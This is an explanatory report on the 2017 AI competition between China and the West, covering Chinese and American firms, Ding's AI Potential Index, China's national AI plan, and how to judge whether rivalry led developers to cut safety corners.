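# The AI race between China and the West in 2017, and whether national competition erodes safety

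## What was being contested, and how to tell whether competition cost safety

The AI race between China and the West is a contest among companies, and among governments, to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer programs that do work which otherwise takes human perception, judgement or language. American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. In July of that year, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Talk of a race revived an older worry, formalized in a 2013 mathematical model, that developers who fear a rival will get there first may skimp on testing and other precautions. Finding out whether they have done so, and whether a foreign rival was the reason, requires examining particular decisions.

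"The West" in this contest means chiefly the United States, with Britain, Canada and the European Union some way behind. Chinese strategists drew a similar map. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, translates a book in which researchers from the technology company Tencent and a government institute describe America as defending its lead, the EU as ambitious and Britain as unwilling to fall behind. They name the United States and Canada as the countries that China followed in issuing a national AI strategy. (Their map also has Japan on it, for its robots.)

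### What there was to lead in

Commercial AI in 2017 was mostly deep learning. A deep-learning program passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, which contain very many adjustable values. Engineers train it by showing it examples and nudging those values until its answers come out right. The method had recently become good at narrow tasks such as recognising what is in a photograph, transcribing speech, translating, playing board games and driving a car on test roads.

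In 2017 a group led from Stanford University launched the AI Index, a set of measures to track AI's progress. The trade publication SupplyChainBrain reported from the index that the error rate in labelling images had fallen from 28.5% in 2010 to under 2.5%. Machines had also matched people at recognising speech in a telephone conversation. But Yoav Shoham, who conceived the index, remarked in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. Nobody was yet selling a chatbot like today's. Google researchers published the design behind these chatbots in 2017, but ChatGPT did not appear until five years later. Machine-learning researchers who answered a survey in 2017 expected that AI would not outdo people at writing a high-school essay until 2026.

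Ding names four things a country needed in order to lead in AI: data, chips, skilled researchers and a commercial AI sector. Data mattered because the programs learn from examples. Chips mattered because training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which graphics processors do quickly. A Microsoft researcher estimated that one speech-recognition project would have taken four years longer without them. Skilled researchers were scarce. Ding includes the commercial sector because somebody had to pay for all this. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, estimated that investment in AI in 2016 was between $26 billion and $39 billion, three times the 2013 level. Most of it was research spending inside large firms such as Amazon, Baidu and Google. Few companies outside the technology sector were using AI at scale.

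Ding scored countries on these four drivers, giving China 17 and the United States 33 on a scale where 100 would mean complete control of the technology. China led only on data, which would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries' scores to be equal. Ding calls the index a rough guess, which is fair because it measures data by the number of mobile-phone users.

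### What racing is supposed to do to safety

An AI race is a contest in which firms or states try to reach an AI capability, or a market, before their rivals. Two pizza shops on the same street can show what may go wrong. Both promise quick delivery, and a rider who waits at every red light arrives two minutes later than one who doesn't. This is a safety trade-off, a choice in which more precaution takes time or money or reduces performance. If an owner has a rule about red lights but stops enforcing it, that is corner-cutting, which means dropping, shortening or postponing a precaution that the developer (here the owner) or its regulator had thought necessary. Once the first shop's pizzas arrive sooner, the second shop starts to lose customers, and its owner has a reason to stop enforcing the rule too. The term race dynamics refers to the way each competitor's speed or risk-taking changes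 what is worthwhile for the others. If both owners stop enforcing the rule, both shops deliver two minutes sooner, but neither wins customers from the other and the junction is more dangerous.

In theory, AI developers face the same structure. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a modelling study, a developer who follows safety procedures spends more and moves more slowly, while one who ignores them moves faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything gained so far. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes what happens next when one company reduces its testing. The others feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would have liked while keeping roughly the same positions. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), companies might in theory keep cutting safety spending until winning was barely worthwhile, even with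 all the advantages of being first.

*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected some conflicting views on how much choice developers have when their competitors race. Elon Musk thought that companies more or less have to race, since a competitor who does will otherwise crush them. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, called corner-cutting selfish, a gamble with everyone's safety for private gain. Greene's account seems incomplete, because the second pizza owner would have preferred that both shops obey the lights. John Havens of the IEEE, an engineers' association, doubted that safety puts a company at a disadvantage, since taking time over standards builds trust and a better product. That will be true where customers can see the difference and care about it. Often they can't or don't, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes a president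 of Ford who liked to say "Safety doesn't sell".

Conn wrote about one of the 23 principles that came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Under this principle, teams that develop AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. More than 150 people attended the conference, but Ding counts just one who worked at a Chinese institution at the time, so if the pressure to hurry came from China, hardly anyone there could have eased it.

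### Three races under one name

Writers on the subject often run together contests that have quite different prizes.

Firms race for a market, and a firm's most pressing competitor may well be in the same city. The winner gets customers and the data and talent that follow them, but a firm that comes second usually survives. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that AI laboratories now change places on the leaderboards every month and that many users switch between models based on cost and convenience. They concede that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether a lasting advantage could emerge.

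States race for economic or military power. Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. A lead in AI is also hard to keep, because ideas spread. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson grant that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but these rest more on factories and craft knowledge than on ideas. Since companies write most of the software, a race between states would reduce safety mainly through what governments control. For example, a regulator might relax a rule, or a ministry might buy a weapon before anyone has finished testing it.

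The third contest is for a single decisive technology. The usual candidates are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of what people can do, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. EA Forum's *AI race* describes this contest as winner-take-all, with a prize that might be a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. Second place may be worth nothing, so the motive to cut corners is strongest here. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would leave less time and money for learning how to control the system, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of it if the alternative was falling behind.

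However, the evidence that both sides are competing is weakest for the race to AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies whose benefits come from widespread use. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all voiced ambitions to build AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 cautiously mentions exploring paths towards it.

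The three overlap in practice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games in which companies and states compete to develop AI. In most games, states competed through their companies, though races also arose between companies alone and directly between states. The Hoover Institution (2026) counts two simultaneous races, one among about five companies and one between two superpowers. A firm can be in both, and if it shortens a test, either race might be the reason.

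### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to sort the cases.

1. Which precaution did the developer or regulator drop, shorten or relax?
2. Was the rival foreign or domestic?
3. What links the rival to the decision: documents, testimony, or only timing?
4. What did the other side do?

A dropped precaution is better evidence than an accident that competition cost safety, because a firm can cut a corner without having a crash, or crash despite doing everything it had planned. Identifying one requires a baseline, such as a policy, test plan or permit condition, showing that somebody had thought the precaution necessary. A developer that never had such a baseline may deserve blame, but not for dropping a precaution under pressure.

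It matters whether rivals are in the same country, because one law can bind two domestic competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that regulation is much harder to extend to a competitor abroad. The distinction between foreign and domestic companies is not always clear, though. Around 2017, the South African group Naspers owned a third of Tencent, Yahoo owned 15% of Alibaba, and Baidu ran two laboratories in Silicon Valley. American investors backed 20 deals in Chinese AI start-ups that year, up from five the year before. Ding sees such ties as a reason not to treat the contest as zero-sum.

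About the best evidence linking competition to a decision about safety is an internal document, written before the decision, that mentions both the rival and the precaution. Testimony is weaker because it comes later, usually from people with a reputation to protect or a grievance to air. The timing of the decision is the weakest evidence, though by far the easiest to find.

The other side's conduct helps test whether race dynamics are at work. If they are, a competitor that weakens its safeguards should make the others more likely to weaken theirs, but sometimes the others strengthen them. In January 2018 the Chinese government issued a standard on personal information that was, on one analyst's reading cited by Ding, more onerous than the EU's data-protection regulation, although a common view in 2017 held that lax privacy rules gave Chinese AI companies an advantage in data. The standard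 may not have been strictly enforced, but a Western official who had loosened privacy rules to keep up with China would have been responding to a rival whose official policy was getting stricter.

### Coincidence and cause

A month after a second pizza shop opens, a rider from the first one runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The new competition may be to blame, or the rider may have been running that light for years. Competition caused the accident only if the rider would have stopped without a rival shop, and the timing of the accident cannot establish that.

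It is harder to tell whether competition causes accidents when a technology is new, because the same event can lead to both. When a technique starts to work, many firms rush into it and release immature machines. Accidents would then rise along with competition even if no firm had changed its precautions because of another. Financial trouble can also lead to accidents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an industrial disaster at a company that had neglected maintenance and staff training as its profits fell. Competition may have contributed to the falling profits, but a company short of cash will cut maintenance whether or not a rival is about to beat it to a discovery.

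A decision-maker may also name a rival who had little to do with the decision. Arbel and Tokson write that a race with China can put real pressure on laboratories or give them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. The two can be hard to separate. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep pace, according to a New Yorker report relayed by Transformer. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. A mention of China in an internal test schedule is therefore stronger evidence that rivalry influenced a decision than a mention in a request for public money or lighter rules.

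A false story about a race can still do damage, however. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, consider the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting. If a regulator drops a rule because they sincerely believe China is about to win, the perceived race caused that decision, even if China was not racing. Showing this requires evidence of what the regulator believed, which is a separate question from how much progress China had made.

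*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, some of whom traced severe harms to competition. One revised their scores after reflecting that corner-cutting could cause catastrophes. These are informed judgements about what could happen, and they do not document any particular decision. Experiments can isolate a cause, but a real product launch cannot be rerun under controlled conditions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, to test whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race.

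When no document shows why a firm dropped a precaution, the next best evidence is a comparison. If another firm faced the same rival and kept the precaution, or if the same firm also dropped it in a market where it had no rival, then the rival is at best part of the explanation. If the only evidence is the timing, the most one can say is that the race may have played a part.

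## Chinese technology firms and their Western rivals in 2017

In 2017, a Chinese technology firm's most pressing rival was usually another Chinese technology firm. One example is Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine. Its revenue grew by only 6% in 2016, after several years of growth between 35% and 55%, according to Bloomberg News' *Baidu Chief Scientist Ng to Depart in Setback for AI Push* (2017). Alibaba had meanwhile taken the lead in digital advertising. Baidu hoped AI would revive its business.

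On 16 January Baidu (2017) announced that Qi Lu, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, would become its chief operating officer. Robin Li, the chairman, called AI a key strategic focus for the next decade. In March Baidu's best-known scientist, Andrew Ng, who had worked on deep learning at Google before he joined Baidu in 2014, said that he was leaving. Quartz quoted him as saying that Baidu's AI group had grown to about 1,300 people, 300 of them in its research arm. Li said that Baidu had spent 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion) on research and development over two and a half years, most of it on AI. After Ng left, Baidu merged its language, deep-learning and data teams into a single group under Wang Haifeng, who reported to Lu, a spokesperson told VentureBeat. It also opened its self-driving software to other companies, under the name Apollo.

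Alibaba, the online retailer, made the year's largest promise on 11 October, when it launched a research programme called the DAMO Academy and said it expected to spend more than $15 billion on research and development over three years (Alibaba, 2017). It planned seven laboratories, in Beijing, Hangzhou, San Mateo, Bellevue, Moscow, Tel Aviv and Singapore. The money had to cover quantum computing and financial technology as well as AI, though Ding counts all of it as AI-related. The China Project's *Alibaba to nearly triple R&D spending to $15 billion over three years* (2017) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.9 billion in 2016 and Amazon $16 billion, against $2.6 billion for Alibaba in its latest financial year. Spread evenly, Alibaba's new budget came to about a third of either American company's annual spending.

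Tencent owns WeChat, a messaging app that then had more than 889 million monthly users. It founded an AI Lab in Shenzhen in 2016, and Reuters (2017) reported that it had poached Zhang Tong, Baidu's former big-data director, to run the lab. In May 2017 Tencent opened a second lab near Seattle under Yu Dong, a speech-recognition researcher from Microsoft (Tencent, 2017). By then the Shenzhen lab had more than 50 scientists and 200 engineers, and over a hundred Tencent products used its work.

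iFlytek, based in Hefei, was smaller and older in the field. Its founder, Liu Qingfeng, had turned down a job at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 1999 to start a speech-recognition company, as TechNode (2018) recounts. The man who had tried to hire him was Kai-Fu Lee, later the best-known advocate of China's chances in AI. iFlytek's first product let people give spoken commands to a PC and cost 2,000 yuan, which was a lot of money. Its revenue in 2017 was about 5.4 billion yuan (roughly $800 million), working back from the growth rate in China Daily's *China's iFlytek net profits up 21.62% in 2018*.

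Two start-ups that sold face recognition attracted the most excitement. In July, SenseTime (2017) announced that it had raised $410 million, which it called a record for a single funding round in AI. On 31 October Megvii (2017), which made the Face++ software, claimed the record with $460 million. The lead investor was a state-controlled fund of 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion), according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition firm Megvii raises $460m*. Ant Financial, Alibaba's payments affiliate, also invested, and its customers could already pay by showing their faces to Megvii's software. SenseTime had more than 400 partners and customers. According to Caixin Global's *Quick Take* (2018), Chinese media credited it with beating Google's and Facebook's systems on a respected face-recognition test in 2014 and 2015.

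### Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon

The American companies had bigger budgets and a head start. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and in May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player at Wuzhen in China. Google also designed its own chips for deep learning, and DeepMind used the second generation to train AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

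Microsoft had run a laboratory in Beijing, later named Microsoft Research Asia, since Kai-Fu Lee set it up in 1998. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, led Facebook's AI laboratory. Ding reports that when asked to compare the United States with China, LeCun pointed to America's advanced laboratories, including Google Brain, OpenAI and his own. Amazon put its assistant Alexa in people's homes and rented out computing power and ready-made AI tools to other businesses.

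These companies could also buy what they lacked. Ding counted 79 acquisitions of AI companies between 2012 and July 2017. American firms made 66 of them, and Baidu made the only three by a Chinese firm.

### Shared people, chips and money

ResNet, a design that made it practical to train neural networks more than a hundred layers deep, is hard to credit to one country. Four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published it in 2015, and it won that year's ImageNet contest in image recognition. By 2017 one of the four worked for Facebook in California and another was Megvii's chief scientist. DeepMind, in London, built the design into AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without studying human games.

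The founders of SenseTime, Megvii and two other leading Chinese face-recognition companies had all done research at places such as Microsoft Research Asia, MIT or Google, according to MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018). Chinese firms also recruited in America. According to Xconomy's *Amid Global Race for A.I. Talent, China’s Tencent Sets Up Seattle Lab*, Tencent's new laboratory was in Bellevue, outside Seattle, where Baidu and Alibaba also had offices. GeekWire reported that Tencent would sponsor local graduate students to work with it. Six of the ten advisers Alibaba named for its DAMO Academy worked at American universities or research institutes.

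Much of the AI computing in both China and the United States ran on American chips. China depended on foreign suppliers for graphics processors, and SenseTime listed Nvidia among its partners and customers. In October 2017 China's science ministry announced a project to build the country's own AI chip, with a target of 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of an Nvidia processor.

American and Chinese investors also funded AI companies in each other's countries. Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, invested an undisclosed sum in SenseTime in November, according to Reuters' *Qualcomm invests in Chinese AI facial recognition startup SenseTime* (2017), and backed eight other Chinese start-ups. The American investor Jim Breyer held an indirect stake in SenseTime. Chinese investors took part in 31 deals with American AI start-ups in 2017, up from 19 in 2016.

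On 13 December, Google announced an AI research centre in Beijing. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who was to lead it, wrote in *Opening the Google AI China Center* (2017) that "the science of AI has no borders". Google had left the Chinese search market in 2010, and fDi Intelligence's *Google investment boosts China's AI aspirations* attributed the decision to open the centre largely to the company's wish to return. The centre lasted two years. Google has since added a note above Li's announcement stating that it does no AI research in China.

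MacroPolo pointed out that Google couldn't have kept its research from China by staying out of the country, because researchers published so much of their work openly. Open publication shortens any developer's lead, so there is less to gain by cutting corners on safety to get ahead. But it also keeps competitors close behind, and a developer who fears being overtaken may hurry more.

### Who was ahead

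Ding scores the two countries with his AI Potential Index, which combines eight measures. Each measure is a country's share of a world total.

| Driver | What Ding counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Funding for makers of reprogrammable chips, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile-phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
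| Research | Presentations at a leading AI conference (AAAI), 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Commercial | Equity funding for AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

China's share of AI start-up funding rose sharply in 2017, from 11.3% a year earlier. But equity funding counts only what investors pay for shares in young companies. It leaves out big firms' spending on their own research, which the McKinsey Global Institute estimates was larger. A few very large rounds can also move the total, and SenseTime and Megvii raised $870 million between them in two. Analysts also disagree on what an AI company is. One estimate put funding for Chinese AI firms at $2.6 billion over the five years to 2016, while another, from the Tencent Research Institute and a data firm, put it at $9.6 billion over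 an unstated period. Funding is also an input, so a boom in it may show only that investors are excited.

China passed the United States in the number of research articles on deep learning in 2014. Its researchers gave a fifth of the presentations at the AAAI conference in 2015, up from an eighth in 2010. Fei-Fei Li cited a much higher figure, 43% of the content of the top 100 AI journals in 2015. The two figures are not directly comparable because the AAAI count classifies researchers by where their employer is, so a Chinese scientist at Google in California counts as American. Li wrote only of "Chinese authors" and did not say where they worked. The AAAI count also includes every co-author, which gives papers with many authors extra weight.

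American and British research had more influence than Chinese research, however, when McKinsey compared countries by H-index. This is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a country's papers have at least *h* citations each. It favours countries that started early, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. It also gives no extra credit for landmark papers, because further citations to a paper already over the threshold don't raise the index.

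The Tencent Research Institute counted employees of AI companies and estimated that the United States had about 78,700 AI researchers and China about 39,200. Other studies used LinkedIn profiles or conference papers and defined AI researchers differently. Headcounts also don't measure experience. Nearly half of the American researchers had worked in the field for more than ten years, compared with a quarter of the Chinese. Combining these shares with the headcounts gives an American lead of about four to one among researchers with more than ten years' experience, though the shares and the headcounts come from different sources.

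The table shows China far behind in chips, but its market-share figure covers semiconductors of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with AI. It leaves out newcomers such as Cambricon, a state-backed start-up whose chips reportedly ran deep-learning programs six times faster than standard graphics processors. It also measures who makes chips, while a company training a program only needs to buy them. In 2017 Chinese companies could mostly buy the chips they needed, although the US government had already blocked the sale of some powerful Intel processors to China.

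Ding does not measure products in use, where China's admirers saw its strength. Ng wrote that hundreds of millions of people used Baidu's AI software every day. iFlytek's voice platform handled over a billion interactions a day, according to Yicai Global's *Iflytek Sets Up USD154 Million Fund to Support AI Development*. But these totals mostly reflect how many people use the app containing the AI. Facebook, which passed two billion monthly users in June 2017, was well ahead of WeChat by that standard. Face recognition is a better example of a Chinese lead in use, because customers were paying with their faces and cities were installing cameras that could identify passers-by.

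### How the index works

Ding averages the measures within each driver and then averages the four drivers. China's score is (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4, or about 17. The United States' score is (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4, or about 33.

Hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. Without it, China would score 21 and the United States 28, so if chips were freely on sale, the two countries were much closer than in Ding's headline result. Replacing all three commercial measures with 2017 start-up funding, the one most favorable to China, gives China 23 and the United States 32.

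China leads in data, which Qi Lu of Baidu called the "primary means of production" in AI. He argued that this lead would outweigh China's other deficits. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, China's weighted total is 48.5 + 20*w* and America's is 124.6 + 5.5*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 5.2. Ding writes "over four", which is true but understates his own result. With equal weights, China's share of the world's data would have to exceed America's by 76 percentage points for the totals to match.

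The data measure is the least reliable. Ding counted mobile users because he couldn't find figures for the American share of the world's data. His American total, 416.7 million, exceeds the country's population, so it must count subscriptions. Counting users also misses differences in use, since a phone used for everything generates far more data than one used mostly for calls. Ding mentions an estimate, from a report that Lee co-wrote, that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans.

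### Lee's case for China

Kai-Fu Lee set out the opposing view in *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018. Lee knew both sides well, having worked at Microsoft and then run Google's business in China. He also had a financial interest in Chinese start-ups through Sinovation Ventures, the investment firm he headed.

Lee thought that the big discovery, deep learning, had already been made and that what remained was mostly to apply it. If so, a country needs many competent engineers and as much data as possible, and no longer needs the most brilliant researchers, because an ordinary team with enough examples can train a better program than a gifted team with few. China had the engineers, and it had the data because its people did so much through their phones and its rules on collecting data were looser. "If data is the new oil, then China is the new Saudi Arabia," Lee said. He added that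 Chinese entrepreneurs were more aggressive than American ones and worried less about intellectual property, and that the government supported them.

Breyer told Fortune (2018) that China had an advantage in face recognition because of privacy protections in the United States and the EU, and that some of the best such technology he had seen was Chinese. In this case a Western safeguard does look like a handicap. But Breyer was describing a difference between countries, and he did not claim that anyone in the West had relaxed a privacy rule to catch up.

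Lee's argument about data is weaker. He compares data to oil, but data is less versatile. A record of what people in Shenzhen buy for lunch is of little use for diagnosing tumours or translating Spanish. Ding and two co-authors, who reviewed the book in *Foreign Affairs*, objected that Lee had overgeneralised the usefulness of Chinese data sets and overstated the benefits of state investments, which often disappoint.

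Lee's other claim, that China would be better at putting AI to work, depends on the type of business. China's internet companies were very good at it. But a general-purpose technology yields its benefits when factories, hospitals and farms adopt it, and *China's AI Implementation Gap*, by Ding, finds that China is weak at this kind of adoption, citing regulatory obstacles and its limited adoption of earlier information technologies. Adoption across such sectors seems the better test of Lee's claim, since a country can have the world's busiest payment apps while its factories barely use software.

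### The paper that the counts missed

Lee's premise that the great discoveries were over was already out of date when his book appeared. In June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, had published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper described the Transformer, a new design for programs that handle language.

Earlier programs mostly processed a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a summary, so they tended to lose information about much earlier words. A Transformer compares every word with every other word and learns how much weight to give each. In "the rider missed the light because it was broken", the program can connect "it" directly to "light". These comparisons can run at the same time, which suits graphics processors, so developers could train much larger programs on much more text. The T in ChatGPT stands for Transformer, and the leading Chinese chatbots use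 the design too.

Commentators on the AI race took little notice of "Attention Is All You Need", and the usual measures would hardly have helped them notice it. The paper's best translation program trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, at a negligible cost relative to Alphabet's research budget. No start-up raised money for it. It added only one to the count of papers, and it appeared at a conference that Ding's index doesn't cover. Google had published it for anyone to read, so it gave the United States no secret. But it increased the value of having very many chips, which suggests that Ding was right to include hardware in his index, even if he measured it crudely.

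### What the firms said and did about safety

The large American companies had begun to talk to one another about safety. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice. Baidu became its first Chinese member in October 2018. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also did some technical work on safety, and in June 2017 they showed how to train a program on human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and picked the one they preferred, and the program learned from their choices what they wanted. Companies later trained chatbots in a similar way. In October 2017 DeepMind set up a research unit on ethics and society.

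In 2017 no AI developer had a safety framework, which is a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, such as holding back a product. The first of these appeared in 2023. Because general AI research had few agreed precautions in 2017, it is hard to show that a firm cut corners on it. Self-driving cars were an exception because they had test plans and permits.

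Chinese firms had little part in the Western discussion. Andrew Ng, who left Baidu a few months later, was the only person from a Chinese institution at the Asilomar conference. He was not much worried by the more dramatic risks and had compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. These figures measure participation in efforts that Westerners organised, so they can't show what Chinese researchers thought.

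The best evidence of what they thought is a book that the Tencent Research Institute and a government research academy published in November 2017, which also contains the map of rival countries that Ding translated. One chapter discusses the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The spells presumably refer to *Journey to the West*, the classic Chinese novel in which a monk recites a spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head whenever he misbehaves. Another chapter argues for making more data available, without which many AI applications would be "water without a source". Both positions could be sincere, although Tencent stood to make money only from the wider access to data.

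At the seminar that launched the book, Shen Weixing, dean of law at Tsinghua University, said that people should embrace AI's development and not worry too much about it. But Li Guobin, who headed a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems before they arose. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek told an audience in Las Vegas that AI would replace many jobs within ten years but that robots would not become self-aware for another thirty, according to Yicai Global.

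The face-recognition companies treated safety as a market. SenseTime listed it among the industries it served, along with finance and smart cities, and Megvii advertised its strength in "urban security". Caixin Global cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government used SenseTime's systems in a national network of more than 170 million cameras. The danger in that use was effective surveillance rather than a malfunction. When Google announced its Beijing centre, the newsletter writer Bill Bishop asked how the company would keep its research out of China's security apparatus. MacroPolo expected Google to avoid selling products to the police but doubted that any company could keep its basic research from being used elsewhere, since a better network for playing Go may also be better at finding a face in a crowd.

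The Tencent book also argued for taking ethics seriously on competitive grounds, so that China could help write the guidelines for AI and go from follower to leader in regulating it. An early chance came when the main international standards bodies formed a joint committee on AI. A senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, became its chairman, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. Someone familiar with the discussions told Ding that rivals had fought hard over both the chairmanship and the location.

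## China's national AI plan of July 2017 and the Western response

In the last week of May 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's best Go player, lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. The Chinese have played Go since the Zhou dynasty, and AlphaGo belonged to an American company. Quartz reported that Ke had written before the match that the future belonged to AI. According to the media scholar Gabriele de Seta, few people in China could follow the games live because the authorities banned local websites from carrying the match in any form, including written commentary.

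On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the New Generation Plan), which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many writers have linked the plan to the Go matches by calling the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened Americans into spending heavily on science.

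### What the Go matches can explain

The best evidence for the claim is testimony. Ding relates that two professors who had advised the government on its plan told the New York Times, which did not name them, that AlphaGo's mastery of Go made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy. Kai-Fu Lee helped spread the phrase. In a passage the Asia Society published, he describes AlphaGo's victories as both a challenge and an inspiration to people in Zhongguancun, the Beijing technology district where he had his office. But he admitted in his 2018 book that the excitement "didn't quite rival" America's reaction to Sputnik.

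People who use the phrase disagree about which match it refers to. Harvard's Belfer Center applies it to AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, in March 2016. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* applies it to Ke's defeat fourteen months later. Ke's defeat came too late to explain much about the plan. Wan Gang, the science minister, had already said in March 2017 that a national AI plan was on its way. The State Council completed the plan on 8 July, six weeks after Ke's last game, and experts from across the bureaucracy helped draft it, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*.

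The policy predates both matches. In July 2015 the government's "Internet Plus" programme aimed to build up leading AI companies, and in 2016 the State Council put AI sixth among 69 tasks for strategic industries. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) proposed research fields that reappear in the plan, such as crowd intelligence and human-machine hybrids. In February 2017 the government made "AI 2.0" one of its science megaprojects. The Wilson Center (2017), a research institute in Washington, called AI a "darling child" in its June survey of Chinese planning.

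China would therefore almost certainly have had an AI plan in 2017 even if Ke had not played. The match may have added urgency and certainly added publicity. Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 is more likely to have raised AI's priority. It set off that year's biggest spike in Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence", and a month later military thinkers held a workshop on what it meant for command in war. MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future* describes a Go teacher at Wuzhen who no longer cared about the results and was wondering how AI could help him teach.

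American policy may have shaped the plan more than American software did. Ding reports that the Chinese military put more money into AI after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" in 2014, a strategy for keeping its technological edge. The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, and some analysts think the Chinese drafters knew them well. Foreign Policy ran a 2017 article titled *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Similar wording is decent evidence that a foreign rival influenced the drafters, but Ding cautions against "mirror-imaging", or assuming that others react to events as one would oneself.

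### Three stages and their targets

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy, gives the plan in English. The State Council set goals for three dates, each with a target in yuan for the AI industry's output. The dollar figures come from Ding.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) |
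| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | over 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | Be the world's main AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan ($151 billion) | over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

The targets measure gross output, which includes an industry's sales to other industries as well as to final users, so it counts some value twice. A chip, for example, counts once when a robot maker buys it and again in the price of the robot. "Core" AI probably meant general-purpose work such as chips, algorithms and computer vision, with smart cars and robots among the related industries, though Ding calls the line between the two categories fuzzy.

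According to a market-research firm that Ding cites, China's AI industry produced 10 billion yuan in 2016 and would produce about 15 billion in 2017. The plan's target of 150 billion by 2020 therefore required tenfold growth in three years, or about 115% a year. Reaching the 2025 target of 400 billion would then take growth of only 22% a year, and the 2030 target would take 20%. Perhaps the planners expected unusually fast growth until 2020. They may also have counted more companies as AI companies than the market researchers did, which would have made the first target much easier to meet.

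The plan's drafters claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in published papers and patents, but acknowledged that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay from the think tank New America, supports their assessment of chips. It reports that the only Chinese maker of graphics processors backed by the state's chip fund was at least ten years behind the leaders, and that the fund was focused mainly on memory chips and factories.

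Rivalry was only one of the plan's motives. Its opening pages call AI a new focus of international competition, but they also cite economic growth, an ageing population, health care and "social stability", for which the drafters thought AI irreplaceable. Rogier Creemers, one of the translators, contrasts the plan with America's moon landing, which had a single clear objective. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, describe the plan as closer to a list for Santa Claus, with little on how to achieve its goals beyond spending money. Creemers also warns against dismissing it as paperwork, because officials had committed real political capital to it.

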